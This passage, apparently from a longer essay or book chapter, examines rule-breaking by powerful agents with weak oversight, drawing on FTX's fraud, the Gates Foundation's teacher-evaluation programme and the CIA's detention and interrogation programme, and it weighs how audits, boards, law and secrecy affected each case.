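In 2005 Adams, Almeida and Ferreira found that, as they had predicted, the stock returns of large American firms varied more when the chief executive had more power over decisions, for example as the firm's founder. This does not by itself prove that power is the cause, because founders may be more common in risky industries, and firms in volatile markets may give their chief executives more power so they can act quickly. Variance also matters less in a company than in a country, because investors can hold shares in many firms, while citizens have only one government.

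The Brazilian audits give some support to the last row of the table. Avis and colleagues found that earlier audits mainly reduced the worst corruption. Only 1% of previously audited towns had as much corruption as the worst 9% of the other towns, while the cleanest towns in both groups had similar levels. Audits may therefore remove disasters without holding back good performance. But the study counted only corrupt acts, so it could not show whether fear of auditors also stopped mayors from trying useful things.

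### Laws that nobody enforces

Diplomats and mayors changed their behaviour when breaking the law carried real penalties, but heads of government often face laws that no court will enforce against them. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that officials obey such laws less than lawyers assume. An official's compliance is weak evidence against his claim if she wanted to do what the law requires anyway. The test is whether she obeys when she is convinced that breaking the law would be better.

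Posner and Vermeule take a similar but more sweeping view of American presidents in *The Executive Unbound* (2011), arguing that politics restrains presidents and law does not. Their proposals for how presidents could bind themselves also relied mostly on political penalties. In *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (2014), Mortenson replies with evidence from Jack Goldsmith, who under George W. Bush headed the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice. Goldsmith describes a large network of lawyers, investigators and auditors inside and outside the government who watch what the president does.

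One of Goldsmith's own experiences comes close to the test. His office spent months looking for a lawful way to continue an important counterterrorism programme without finding one. David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, told Goldsmith that he would have the blood of a hundred thousand people on his hands after the next attack. Despite these enormous stakes, and although he badly wanted the programme to go ahead, Goldsmith would not say that the law allowed it.

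His refusal alone doesn't show whether he respected the law for its own sake, feared for his professional reputation, or worried about a later investigation. Mortenson argues that law matters as long as people care about it, and that Posner and Vermeule would be right only by definition if they counted this concern as one more political preference. But the motive matters for predicting what officials will do in secret, because fear of exposure fades when exposure is unlikely, while respect for the law might not.

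Courts have also had more effect than we would expect if only politics constrained officials. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, judges ruled for the prisoner in more than half of the cases they decided. The government had released over 80% of the prisoners who won by the time Mortenson wrote. Congress also stopped President Obama from moving detainees to the United States. This is weaker evidence that law constrains officials, because the members of Congress who blocked him were also doing what many voters wanted.

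Mortenson accepts that the record is mixed. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed to limit the president's use of force, did little to restrain Clinton over Kosovo or Obama over Libya. The court that supervises intelligence surveillance refused none of about 1,800 government requests in 2012. The judges may have been too deferential, or government lawyers may have dropped weak requests before any judge saw them. Neither side can say how often presidents obey laws they would rather break, because successful secret breaches stay hidden.

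The lawyers in Goldsmith's account may be useful even if they can't punish a president. Since the intelligence scandals of the 1970s, American law has required the president to approve covert actions personally and report them to Congress. Someone therefore has to write the plan down and explain it to people who might object. Those people then have a chance to find a mistake before it does harm, a chance the auditors in Brazil rarely had. How well this works depends on whether the president's staff choose advisers who will object.

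Mortenson's last worry is that scholars could weaken the law by teaching that it does not bind presidents. A president who openly ignores an unenforced law could weaken it in the same way. This is the harm of bad precedent that Bentham describes.

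## Two large funders, FTX and the Gates Foundation

Most of the officials in these studies broke rules for their own benefit. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was getting rich to give the money away. The Gates Foundation also spends large sums on other people. It has obeyed the law, but hardly anyone outside the foundation can overrule its decisions.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

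Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and he controlled both. By 2022 FTX's customers were trading $10–15 billion a day. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker 2026), the appeals court's opinion upholding his conviction, describes two routes by which customers' deposits reached Alameda. Some customers who thought they were paying money into FTX were paying it into Alameda's bank account. The other route was through FTX's software, where Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written in special privileges so that Alameda could withdraw as much as it liked. These privileges gave Alameda a $65 billion credit line.

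An exchange can have good reasons to lend to a firm like Alameda, which made it easier for other customers to trade by constantly offering to buy and sell. But by June 2022, after cryptocurrency prices crashed, Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by only about $10 billion, less than a sixth of its credit line. When its lenders recalled some of their loans, Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' money. Caroline Ellison, who was then running Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to do this and to send a lender a false balance sheet. Customers' money also went to investments, political donations and property.

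On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them all, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the trial judge's figures reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

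FTX lacked nearly every internal check that might have stopped this. John Ray, the restructuring specialist who took over as chief executive, told the bankruptcy court in his first statement that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Kitco News' *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures* (2023) summarises his team's first report, which found that FTX also lacked proper records and financial controls. According to Daniel (2023), the report accused executives of laughing about losing track of millions of dollars and of cracking down on people who pointed out problems. Bankman-Fried testified that his biggest mistake was not having a risk management team or a chief risk officer.

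Several insiders saw that something was wrong. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, testified that he often told Bankman-Fried he was worried about the company's spending on property and celebrity endorsements, and that he later wanted to resign because he knew he was taking part in a crime. The company's general counsel, Can Sun, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money and was not surprised to hear that the facts supported none. If the company had had a working board, both men could have taken their concerns to someone above Bankman-Fried.

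### Calculation, greed or honest error

Ellison had dated Bankman-Fried on and off since 2018 and knew his views well. In *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, Weiss (2023) reports that Ellison described him to the jury as a utilitarian who thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit that framework. She said his views gradually influenced hers. When she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that within a few years she would be sending lenders false balance sheets and taking customers' money.

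Ellison was testifying under a cooperation agreement and had a reason to present herself as someone Bankman-Fried had led astray. A secret recording of a staff meeting during the collapse, before she had any agreement with prosecutors, supports part of her account. In it, she told employees that Bankman-Fried had decided to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money. The recording is evidence that he made the decision, but it doesn't show why.

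If he was sincere, he was a naive consequentialist, and a simplified example shows how much such a person can leave out. Suppose a founder owns an honest exchange worth $15 billion and a failing trading firm that would be worth $10 billion if it survived. He has promised both to charity, and he thinks a dollar does ten times as much good given to charity as in a customer's account. He can try to rescue the trading firm by secretly using $10 billion of customers' money. If the rescue works, the customers lose nothing and charity gains $10 billion, which he counts as 100 units of good. If it fails, the customers lose their money and the exchange collapses too. The table applies the break-even test from the earlier model and includes all the harm from being caught in the loss.

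| What the founder counts as lost if the rescue fails | Loss in units | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' money | 10 | 9% |
| Customers' money and the exchange | 160 | 62% |
| Both, and $5 billion in gifts from donors whom the scandal puts off | 210 | 68% |

A founder who counts only the customers' loss will go ahead even if he thinks the rescue will probably fail. Most of what he leaves out is the good he could have done honestly. The figures are invented, and a real founder who knew that his exchange could not survive without the trading firm would have less to lose. But he does not need to value honesty for its own sake to make the corrected calculation.

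Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, took seriously the idea that Bankman-Fried was a calculating gambler. At sentencing he recalled Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried would toss a coin if one outcome destroyed the world and the other made it more than twice as good. This resembles Tyler Cowen's hypothetical bet on a second Earth, which Bankman-Fried had accepted.

Another reading is that he was greedy and used morality as a cover. Ray's team blamed hubris, incompetence and greed, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *FTX Collapsed Due to 'Hubris, Incompetence, and Greed,' Says First Debtors' Report*. The appeals court wrote that he had used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" and paid for a lavish lifestyle with customers' money.

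The best-known evidence for this reading is an exchange of messages between Bankman-Fried and Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist, which she published in November 2022, a few days after the bankruptcy. She asked whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this was a lot of it, though not all. He later said he had meant the things companies do to look good, not his own giving.

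The messages are less decisive than they look, because Bankman-Fried also took back what he had told Piper that summer, that people should not do unethical things for the sake of a greater good. If he had only pretended to reject such reasoning, he might have been a sincere naive consequentialist. The two readings are also compatible, since someone can believe that his wealth and influence will do enormous good and still spend some of the money on a pleasant life in the Bahamas. Political donations fit both readings especially well, since they bought him influence whatever he meant to do with it.

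Bankman-Fried testified that he had not defrauded anyone or taken customers' funds, and that he learned only in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion. He said he believed that, even with that debt included, Alameda had $10 billion more in assets than in liabilities, so everyone could be repaid. The jury didn't believe him, and Kaplan said at sentencing that he had repeatedly committed perjury.

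An honest belief that he could repay the money would not have given Bankman-Fried a legal defence. As Parker explains, a person commits fraud by taking money through deception, even if he expects the victims to benefit in the end. A consequentialist, however, has to ask whether the victims lost in the end. Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) quotes the lawyer Jeffrey Fisher saying "the victims did not lose money". Molly White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, notes that some of FTX's investments, especially its stake in the AI company Anthropic, made large gains after the collapse and helped repay customers.

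Most customers were due to receive more than their accounts were worth in dollars on the day FTX went bankrupt, but cryptocurrency prices were very low that day. A customer who held one bitcoin had a claim of about $17,000, and by the time a judge approved the repayment plan in October 2024, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. Customers also went without their money for two years or more, and some had lost access to their life savings. Even if every customer had profited, nobody could have relied on that in 2022, and by Hobbes's test a lucky accident does not make a breach reasonable.

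### Caught after all

In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture order on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he had applied for a presidential pardon that same week. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he argued that the Court should decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in such trials and whether the forfeiture is constitutional. As far as public reports show, the petition was still pending in early December 2026.

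A single leaked document started the run that ruined Bankman-Fried, and within weeks he was under arrest. For several years before that, he had seemed like an agent whom no one could stop. He ran both companies and had become an important political donor, and celebrities advertised his exchange. Ellison testified that he once gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States.

An agent who breaks a rule because she thinks nobody can punish her can be as wrong about that as about the benefits. She may never have learned what would expose her, like the Brazilian mayors before their first audit. The larger she is, the more damage such a mistake does.

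Bankman-Fried may not have thought he was beyond punishment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he had documents backdated and gave lenders and investors false figures. He would have had little need to do this if he had thought exposure harmless. More likely, he expected to put the money back before anyone noticed. Ellison seems to have been less hopeful. In FTX's last week, she wrote to him that she had felt an increasing dread of that day for a long time.

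### What effective altruists concluded

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. Bankman-Fried was one of its largest donors. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a lot of money and give it away. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill and the rest of the team at its main charitable fund resigned.

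Most prominent members concluded that the movement should reject rule-breaking for the greater good more firmly and more publicly. MacAskill wrote that if people at FTX had committed fraud, they had entirely abandoned the movement's principles, and he cited passages from his own and others' books that warned against such reasoning. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, posted an essay on the EA Forum titled *We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable*. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct the movement's largest remaining source of money, had argued in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that people should not try to maximise one thing when they are so unsure what it should be. He thought ordinary decency and moderation protected most effective altruists, but he worried about the rest.

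One weakness of these statements as evidence is that the movement had already published warnings against naive consequentialism, which its most famous donor had presumably heard. The warnings failed to persuade him if he was sincere, and better ones would have made no difference if he wasn't.

Other members concluded that the movement needed independent boards and ways to report misconduct more than it needed better moral philosophy. In 2018 a group of Alameda's early staff, many of them effective altruists, left after a dispute with Bankman-Fried over his management and his attitude to risk. *Time* reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the movement about him. Nobody had the job of investigating such warnings, and the people who heard them led organisations that later stood to benefit from his money.

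A minority thought rigid rules were the wrong lesson. They pointed out that the fraud was a disaster by consequentialist standards too, so anyone who had estimated its consequences properly would have rejected it. An absolute ban on deception would also forbid a lie that saves a refugee from her pursuers. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell took a position between the two in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, published in the month of the collapse. He argued that utilitarians can distrust any calculation that seems to favour a serious wrong without giving up their theory.

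The minority are right that FTX does not refute consequentialism. But they have to explain how someone in Bankman-Fried's position could have been relied on to weigh the consequences correctly, when he had a great deal to gain from getting them wrong and nobody to check his reasoning. Ellison's testimony is also a problem for them. Her standards shifted over several years, and a person whose standards are shifting will find each new exception only slightly worse than the last. A fixed rule would have given her a definite point at which to notice the change. The rule could have forbidden lying to lenders without being absolute, for example by making an exception for lying to murderers.

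### The Gates Foundation's teaching programme

In 2009 the Gates Foundation began the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, a programme to improve teaching in American schools. It covered three school districts, in Florida, Tennessee and Pennsylvania, and four groups of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The Florida district, Hillsborough County, had about 200,000 pupils. The schools scored their teachers by watching lessons and measuring how much pupils' test results improved. They used the scores to decide whom to hire, train, promote, pay more or dismiss. The programme aimed to give pupils, particularly those from poor and minority families, better teachers and so raise their results and their chances of finishing school.

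The RAND Corporation published the final evaluation with the American Institutes for Research in 2018. The programme had cost about $575 million by 2016, of which the foundation paid about $212 million. The rest came mostly from the schools' own budgets and from government grants, so the foundation's gift also determined how other people spent about $363 million. The researchers found that by 2014–15, pupils' test results, graduation rates and access to good teachers were not dramatically better than in similar schools that had not taken part. Results varied by place, with some gains and some losses.

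The evaluators could not say for certain why the programme had failed. Schools had dismissed few teachers for poor performance, and some had not carried out the whole plan. Many of the comparison schools had also begun to evaluate their teachers more strictly, because the federal government was rewarding states that required this. If stricter evaluation helped both groups, the comparison would understate its benefits. But in 2021 Bleiberg and colleagues found that these state reforms, on average, had no effect on pupils' results either. The foundation had supported such reforms, so its mistake may have affected schools well beyond the seven places it funded.

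The foundation made this mistake without breaking any rule. It published its plans, and the districts chose to apply. The idea was not foolish either, since a similar system in Washington, DC, which tied large bonuses and a real threat of dismissal to teachers' scores, does seem to have improved teaching. But a consequentialist has to count what else the foundation could have done with the money. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones can save a life for roughly $5,000, so the foundation's $212 million could have saved about 42,000 people. The foundation might not have spent the money that way, but an honest error on this scale can do as much harm as a large fraud.

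Inside the foundation, only its three trustees could have stopped the programme. At the time they were Bill Gates, Melinda Gates and their friend Warren Buffett, who had promised the foundation much of his own fortune. American tax authorities and state attorneys general can act against a foundation that enriches its founders, but not against one that funds a bad idea. Voters could not remove the trustees, though they could remove elected school boards, and each district could refuse the money or withdraw.

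Hillsborough partly withdrew in 2015, when its reserves were shrinking and a new superintendent decided to dismantle much of the evaluation system. The foundation paid about $80 million of the $100 million it had announced for the district. The district therefore provided some correction, but only after six years, and mainly because the programme had become expensive for it. It would have had less reason to complain if the foundation had covered the full cost.

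The foundation also paid for the evaluation that documented the failure, though nobody required it to do this or to let the researchers publish an unflattering report. This was limited self-binding, because RAND could embarrass the foundation but not stop it. The final report appeared two years after the period it covered, although there had been earlier findings, and Gates had already announced in 2017 that the foundation would not fund new projects based on rating teachers. But unlike the auditors in Brazil, RAND measured whether honest spending had worked.

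### Whom a foundation answers to

The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that foundations are an oddity in a democracy because they are not accountable to customers or voters. A company that sells something useless loses its customers, but a foundation has nothing to sell, and the people who receive its money have a strong incentive to praise it. Voters can remove a politician whose policies fail, but they cannot remove a foundation's trustees, even when the trustees are changing public schools. American law requires little of a foundation beyond giving away or spending about 5% of its assets each year and filing a public tax return, and it lets a foundation last forever. The public also pays for part of this private power, because donors get tax relief on their gifts.

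Reich nevertheless defends foundations on the basis of the same facts. Companies avoid projects that will not pay for decades, and politicians avoid those that will not succeed before the next election. Foundations can take such risks because neither investors nor voters can punish them for failing. They can try out policies over a long period, and governments can adopt the ones that work. Andrew Carnegie, for example, paid for public library buildings, but only where the town agreed to provide a site and pay for the library's upkeep, so taxpayers' representatives had to approve.

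This is the best argument that a lack of accountability can do good. It fits the break-even model, in which overseers who obstruct good acts as often as bad ones add nothing. But it justifies freedom to experiment, and to fail at reasonable cost, only if someone finds out whether the experiment worked before others copy it. The teaching programme only partly met this standard. It ran for years and had a serious evaluation, but most states had adopted similar policies long before the final results were in.

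Reich's argument also does not justify a foundation in deceiving people or breaking its promises. The districts had to know what they were agreeing to for their consent to count as a check, and they had to be able to rely on the money to plan for a long experiment. Bankman-Fried was also running a risky experiment, but his customers did not know they were part of it.

### Comparing the two funders

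Bankman-Fried was in some ways more accountable than the Gates Foundation. He had no functioning board, but his customers could withdraw their money, and they ended his career in nine days by doing so once they learned what Alameda owned. The Gates Foundation can't face a similar run because it owns its money. Yet it behaved better, despite having less to fear from outsiders. Like the case of the Norwegian diplomats, this counts against any simple claim that unaccountable agents behave badly. However, a foundation that is already rich also has less reason to take other people's money than a trading firm that is about to fail.

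Two cases can show that something is possible, but not how common it is. FTX is famous because it collapsed, and a similar fraud whose perpetrators repaid the money in time would have left no trial record. The Gates programme is well known partly because the foundation paid for an evaluation, while foundations that never evaluate their work produce no such reports. The two funders also differed in their business, their age, their founders' characters and the pressure they were under, so nobody can say which difference explains their conduct. To estimate how often large funders are right when they break rules, researchers would need a list of such decisions drawn up before anyone knew the results.

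The cases help show which safeguard would have caught each mistake. A rule against exchanges lending out customers' deposits without permission would have prevented most of the harm at FTX, and an accountant could have checked compliance in an afternoon if the books were honest. No such rule would have saved the teaching programme, because the foundation was doing nothing that a sensible rule forbids. Only a test of whether pupils were learning more could have revealed that mistake, and a smaller test, with results before the other states joined, would have done so for less money.

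## The CIA's detention and interrogation programme

Unlike Bankman-Fried, who never asked anyone whether he could use his customers' money, officials at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asked the government's lawyers before they used coercive interrogation on suspected terrorists. The relevant rule was the ban on torture. The United Nations convention against torture, which the United States ratified in 1994, makes no exception for war or emergency, and American law makes torture abroad a crime. Even Nagel's defence of ruthlessness in office does not extend to torture. The CIA and its lawyers denied that its methods were torture, but they defended the methods on the grounds that they would save lives.

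### How the exception was authorised

On 17 September 2001 President George W. Bush signed a secret memorandum that let the CIA capture and hold people who posed a "continuing, serious threat" to Americans or were planning terrorist attacks. The memorandum did not mention interrogation, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The CIA had told the same committee in 1989 that inhumane methods were "counterproductive" and would probably produce false answers.

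In March 2002 the CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior leader of al-Qaeda. It adopted a plan by two contract psychologists who had helped train American airmen to withstand capture but had never interrogated anyone. The CIA did not review its own past experience of coercion or consult other agencies that knew how to question prisoners.

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, reconstructed what happened next in a 2009 report. On 13 July 2002 John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, asked the department either to approve the plan or to promise in advance not to prosecute anyone for it. Michael Chertoff, who ran the department's Criminal Division, refused to make that promise. The representative of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said the bureau would take no part in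 these interrogations, even if they were legal.

John Yoo, who was drafting the department's advice, had planned to leave out possible defences to a charge of torture. After a meeting at the White House on 16 July, he began adding a section on them and another on whether the law could bind the president as commander-in-chief. A colleague who wanted both sections removed recalled Yoo replying, "They want it in there." The investigators thought someone at the meeting had probably asked for the sections, perhaps because of Chertoff's refusal. Yoo recalled that he added them because he and his colleagues thought the opinion was incomplete.

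On 26 July CIA staff decided not to start until they had written approval. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, gave it on 1 August in two memoranda. One defined torture very narrowly and concluded that necessity or self-defence might justify methods that broke the law. The other, which was classified, approved particular methods for Abu Zubaydah.

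Together, the two memoranda came close to providing immunity, though neither promised it. Wendel explains in *Golden Shields* that courts consider it unfair to prosecute someone who reasonably relied on official advice that an act was legal. Jack Goldsmith, who later ran the office, called its opinions the equivalent of "an advance pardon" (quoted in Talking Points Memo, *Goldsmith Legal Memos Were Advance Pardons for Lawbreaking*). Weiner (2012) argues that the office had little or no oversight, although it could issue binding opinions in secret.

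The protection depended on the facts that the CIA supplied. The Justice Department did not check them, and warned that its conclusions might not hold if the facts changed. The Senate committee found that when the CIA discovered an error in what it had supplied, it rarely told the department.

### Who was kept uninformed

The CIA first briefed the leaders of the Senate committee on its interrogation methods in September 2002, after it had begun using them. The committee's Republican minority replied, in a passage reproduced by the blog emptywheel, that the CIA first used them during Congress's August recess. But the CIA did not brief the other members until 6 September 2006, hours before Bush announced the programme to the public. By then 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered custody.

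The White House kept the details from Colin Powell, the secretary of state, and Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, until September 2003. An internal CIA email from July 2003 recorded a fear that Powell would "blow his stack" if he found out. The CIA told some US ambassadors not to discuss the programme with the State Department. The CIA's inspector general, whose job was to investigate wrongdoing inside the agency, learned of the programme only after a prisoner died in November 2002.

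What the president knew is less clear. CIA records suggest that the agency did not brief him on the specific methods before April 2006. By then it had used them on 38 of the 39 people known to have undergone them. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he discussed the methods with the CIA's director in 2002 and approved them. Rizzo disputes this in his own memoirs.

In its formal reply to the committee, the CIA (2013) pointed out that the White House decided who could know about the programme, but admitted it had been comfortable with the restrictions. Secrecy can protect a legitimate operation, but here officials kept information from Powell partly because they expected him to object. They therefore lost the chance to find out whether his objections were sound.

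### What the Senate committee found

The committee's staff spent more than three years reading over six million pages of CIA records. Their full report runs to more than 6,700 pages and remains classified, but the committee published a summary in December 2014.

| Subject | Committee's finding |
|---|---|
| People the CIA held | At least 119 |
| People on whom it used its coercive methods | At least 39 |
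| Those among the 39 who produced no intelligence in CIA custody | 7 |
| People it held who did not meet its own legal standard | At least 26, or 22% |
| Prominent claims of success that the committee examined | 20 |
| Claims among the 20 that it found fundamentally wrong | 20 |

The 26 included a man with an intellectual disability whom the CIA held only to put pressure on a relative, and two of its former informants. One mistake of this kind can lead to another, as when the CIA held two others because of information that a prisoner had made up after being coerced.

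By these figures, the CIA was right about whom to hold in at most 78% of the known cases. Judging whom to hold was probably easier than judging whether coercing a particular person would save lives. The CIA replied that it had wrongly held far fewer than 26 people, but gave no number. It accepted that it had detained some people under a flawed reading of the president's memorandum, and that it had been too slow to free people, since it resolved only three of the 26 cases in less than 31 days.

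The committee rejected the 20 claims of success. In some cases, the success was unrelated to anything a prisoner had revealed during or after coercion. In the rest, the CIA had claimed that coercion produced otherwise unavailable information, but the prisoner had given the information before being coerced or the government already had it from another source.

### How the CIA assessed its own programme

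The two psychologists who devised the methods also used them on prisoners, judged whether prisoners were fit to undergo more, and assessed whether the methods worked. In 2005 they formed a company to do this work, and the CIA paid it $81 million before ending the contract in 2009. The CIA has since conceded that this was a conflict of interest.

The agency's other reviews were little better. Two senior officers relied on briefings from the people running the programme and called it a "success" without assessing the coercive methods. In 2005, after the inspector general recommended a proper study, the CIA asked two outsiders to review the programme. One admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge the methods, but called the programme a "great success". The other concluded that there was no objective way to tell whether the methods worked.

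He had a point, because the CIA had usually begun coercion as soon as a prisoner arrived, so nobody could know what the prisoner would have said under ordinary questioning. CIA officers had no equivalent of the similar schools with which the Gates Foundation's evaluators could at least compare its own. Managers regularly overrode officers who objected to the methods, and supervisors sometimes told them not to put their concerns in writing.

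The CIA warned the White House that ending the programme would lead to loss of life, "possibly extensive", and it tolerated mistakes accordingly. When the inspector general criticised the detention of Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake, the agency took no action against one of the officers responsible. It told Congress that its director thought "the scale tips decisively in favor of accepting mistakes that over connect the dots".

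Whether this break-even judgement was reasonable depends on what the director counted. Suppose that correctly deciding to detain and coerce someone gains 100 units of good, and that an official counts a loss of only 5 when he picks the wrong man. Without correction or sanctions, he should by that count go ahead if he is right more than about 5% of the time. If false leads and lost help from allies raise the loss to 50, he must be right more than 33% of the time. If ordinary questioning would also have produced most of the same information, so that coercion gains only 20, he must be right more than 71% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute over whether the information was "otherwise unavailable" matters so much.

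### What the CIA and its defenders replied

In its reply, the CIA agreed that it had been unprepared, had never properly studied whether its methods worked, and had failed to hold managers responsible. But it insisted that most of the serious failures came in the first few months, before a single office took charge of the programme in early 2003.

The CIA also defended most of the 20 claims of success. By its own count, 11 were consistently accurate and eight contained minor or isolated errors. It admitted that it had repeatedly misdescribed the remaining one by claiming that prisoners' information helped stop an attack on the American consulate in Karachi. The information had revealed plotting, and the consulate improved its security in response.

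The best-known disagreement concerns the courier who led the CIA to Osama bin Laden. The committee found that the agency already had much of the critical information about him from other sources before its interrogations. The CIA answered that he was only one of many bin Laden associates in its files until prisoners' statements showed how important he was. Both accounts could be true, since an old report may not be useful until new information explains it.

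Former directors George Tenet, Porter Goss and Michael Hayden also argued publicly that the programme had saved lives. PBS reported that former officials claimed it had led to the capture of al-Qaeda leaders. They knew the programme first-hand, but they were defending their own decisions.

Six Republican members signed the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Minority Views* (2014), which criticised the majority's analysis but was not based on a separate investigation. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), they agreed with John Brennan, who had called the majority's study a "prosecutor's brief" before he became the CIA's director. In his covering letter to the CIA's reply, however, Brennan called the interrogation methods inappropriate and supported the ban on them. McConnell and Chambliss (2014), in *Chambliss, McConnell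 React to Public Release of Senate Democrats' CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, called the study ideologically motivated and said that it would harm national security.

Nobody can now settle whether milder questioning would have produced the same intelligence. The CIA calls the answer "unknowable" and admits that its earlier claims to know it were sincere but speculative. That admission weakens the case for the programme more than the case against it, because the people who wanted an exception to the ban had to show that they needed one.

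Whether the CIA deliberately misled its overseers is also unresolved. The committee's staff had to infer intentions from documents because they did not interview CIA officers, who faced a criminal investigation at the time. The CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations in 2005, and the White House withheld about 9,400 documents. The Congressional Research Service's *The SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* reports that Republicans withdrew their support for the inquiry in 2009 after the attorney general announced a possible criminal investigation. The study therefore lost the members most likely to challenge its conclusions from within.

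### How late correction came

The CIA itself made the first serious correction. After the death in November 2002, it put one office in charge of its prisons and issued its first formal guidelines in January 2003, by which time it had detained 40 people. Outsiders could do little until they learned about the programme.

| Date | What outsiders did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | Newspapers revealed the first memorandum | The Justice Department withdrew it, but later approved the methods again |
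| November 2005 | *The Washington Post* reported on the secret prisons | Host countries became less willing to keep them |
| December 2005 | Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners | The CIA suspended its coercive methods for a time |
| June 2006 | The Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections applied to al-Qaeda prisoners | The CIA suspended them again |
| March 2008 | Congress tried to limit the CIA to the army's interrogation manual | Bush vetoed the bill |
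| January 2009 | President Obama signed an executive order | It imposed that limit and closed the CIA's prisons |
| November 2015 | Congress put the limit into law | A later president cannot lift it by executive order |

The CIA had detained at least 113 of the 119 prisoners by the end of 2004. It last used its coercive methods in November 2007 and held nobody after April 2008, so Obama's order ended a programme that had already largely stopped. The committee attributes this to press reports, reluctant host countries, and legal and oversight concerns.

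The order was also easy to reverse. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, warned in her foreword to the 2014 study that a later president could undo it "with the stroke of a pen", and asked for a statute. Congress passed one in 2015. A statute is a stronger form of self-binding than an order, but Congress can repeal it and a president's lawyers could still interpret it narrowly.

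Few people were punished. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within the department's legal advice. A special prosecutor reviewed about a hundred cases and fully investigated two deaths, but the department closed both investigations without charges in August 2012 because, Holder said, the admissible evidence would not support a conviction. The CIA says that its own disciplinary proceedings led to sanctions against 16 people, but it accepts that it should have held someone formally accountable for the death in 2002.

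The lawyers also escaped punishment. The Office of Professional Responsibility found that Yoo and his superior, Jay Bybee, had committed misconduct by failing to give candid and objective advice. Margolis (2010), the senior official who decided such cases, overruled that finding in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, while stressing that he did not endorse their work. He held that misconduct required breaking a known and unambiguous obligation, and that the investigators had not identified one. Onlookers cannot easily check whether a lawyer has followed a rule to be candid and objective.

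### Whether immunity and secrecy made mistakes more likely

The CIA's conduct closely followed its legal protection. Its staff waited for written approval in 2002. The agency suspended its coercive methods in 2004 when that approval came into doubt, and resumed them once the Justice Department had reassured it. The diplomats in New York responded similarly to enforcement. The CIA's conduct is also evidence that officials take law seriously even when courts seldom enforce it against them.

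It is harder to say whether CIA officers wanted to obey the law or avoid prison, because the same memoranda gave them both an opinion that the methods were lawful and protection for using them. Rizzo told investigators that he wanted both lawful conduct and "maximum legal protection" for his officers. But someone who wanted only to obey the law would not have needed a promise that nobody would be prosecuted. The officers refused to start without expected immunity, so it probably did weaken the rule's constraint on them.

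Immunity does not explain all of the officers' conduct. The CIA used its coercive methods on at least 17 people without its headquarters' permission, and some officers used methods that the Justice Department had never approved. The memoranda gave them little protection for this. They may have expected that nobody would find out, or they may not have known the rules, since the agency had used the methods for more than three months before it began training interrogators.

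There is also a good reason to protect officials who rely on legal advice, since without protection they might refuse lawful and useful orders for fear of what the next government would do. But this protection is dangerous when the people who want it can influence the advice, and that danger outlasted the programme. In October 2025, Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* argued that a "golden shield", Rizzo's name for this kind of legal opinion, still protects officials from prosecution by a later administration.

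Secrecy probably made the CIA less reliable too. It kept out FBI interrogators who wanted access to the prisoners, and it left the Justice Department dependent on the CIA's account of the facts. The FBI's refusal to take part should also have made the CIA less confident, as the unilateralist's curse implies, although the FBI may have been worried about its own legal position. Secrecy also prolonged some wrongful detentions. The CIA admits it held some people longer than it should have because they had seen a secret prison and could reveal it.

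Openness would not have prevented every mistake. The public knew about the military prison at Guantánamo Bay, yet many of its prisoners later won their cases in court. But judges heard those prisoners' cases, while no one outside the CIA knew where most of its prisoners were.

### What it cost the state

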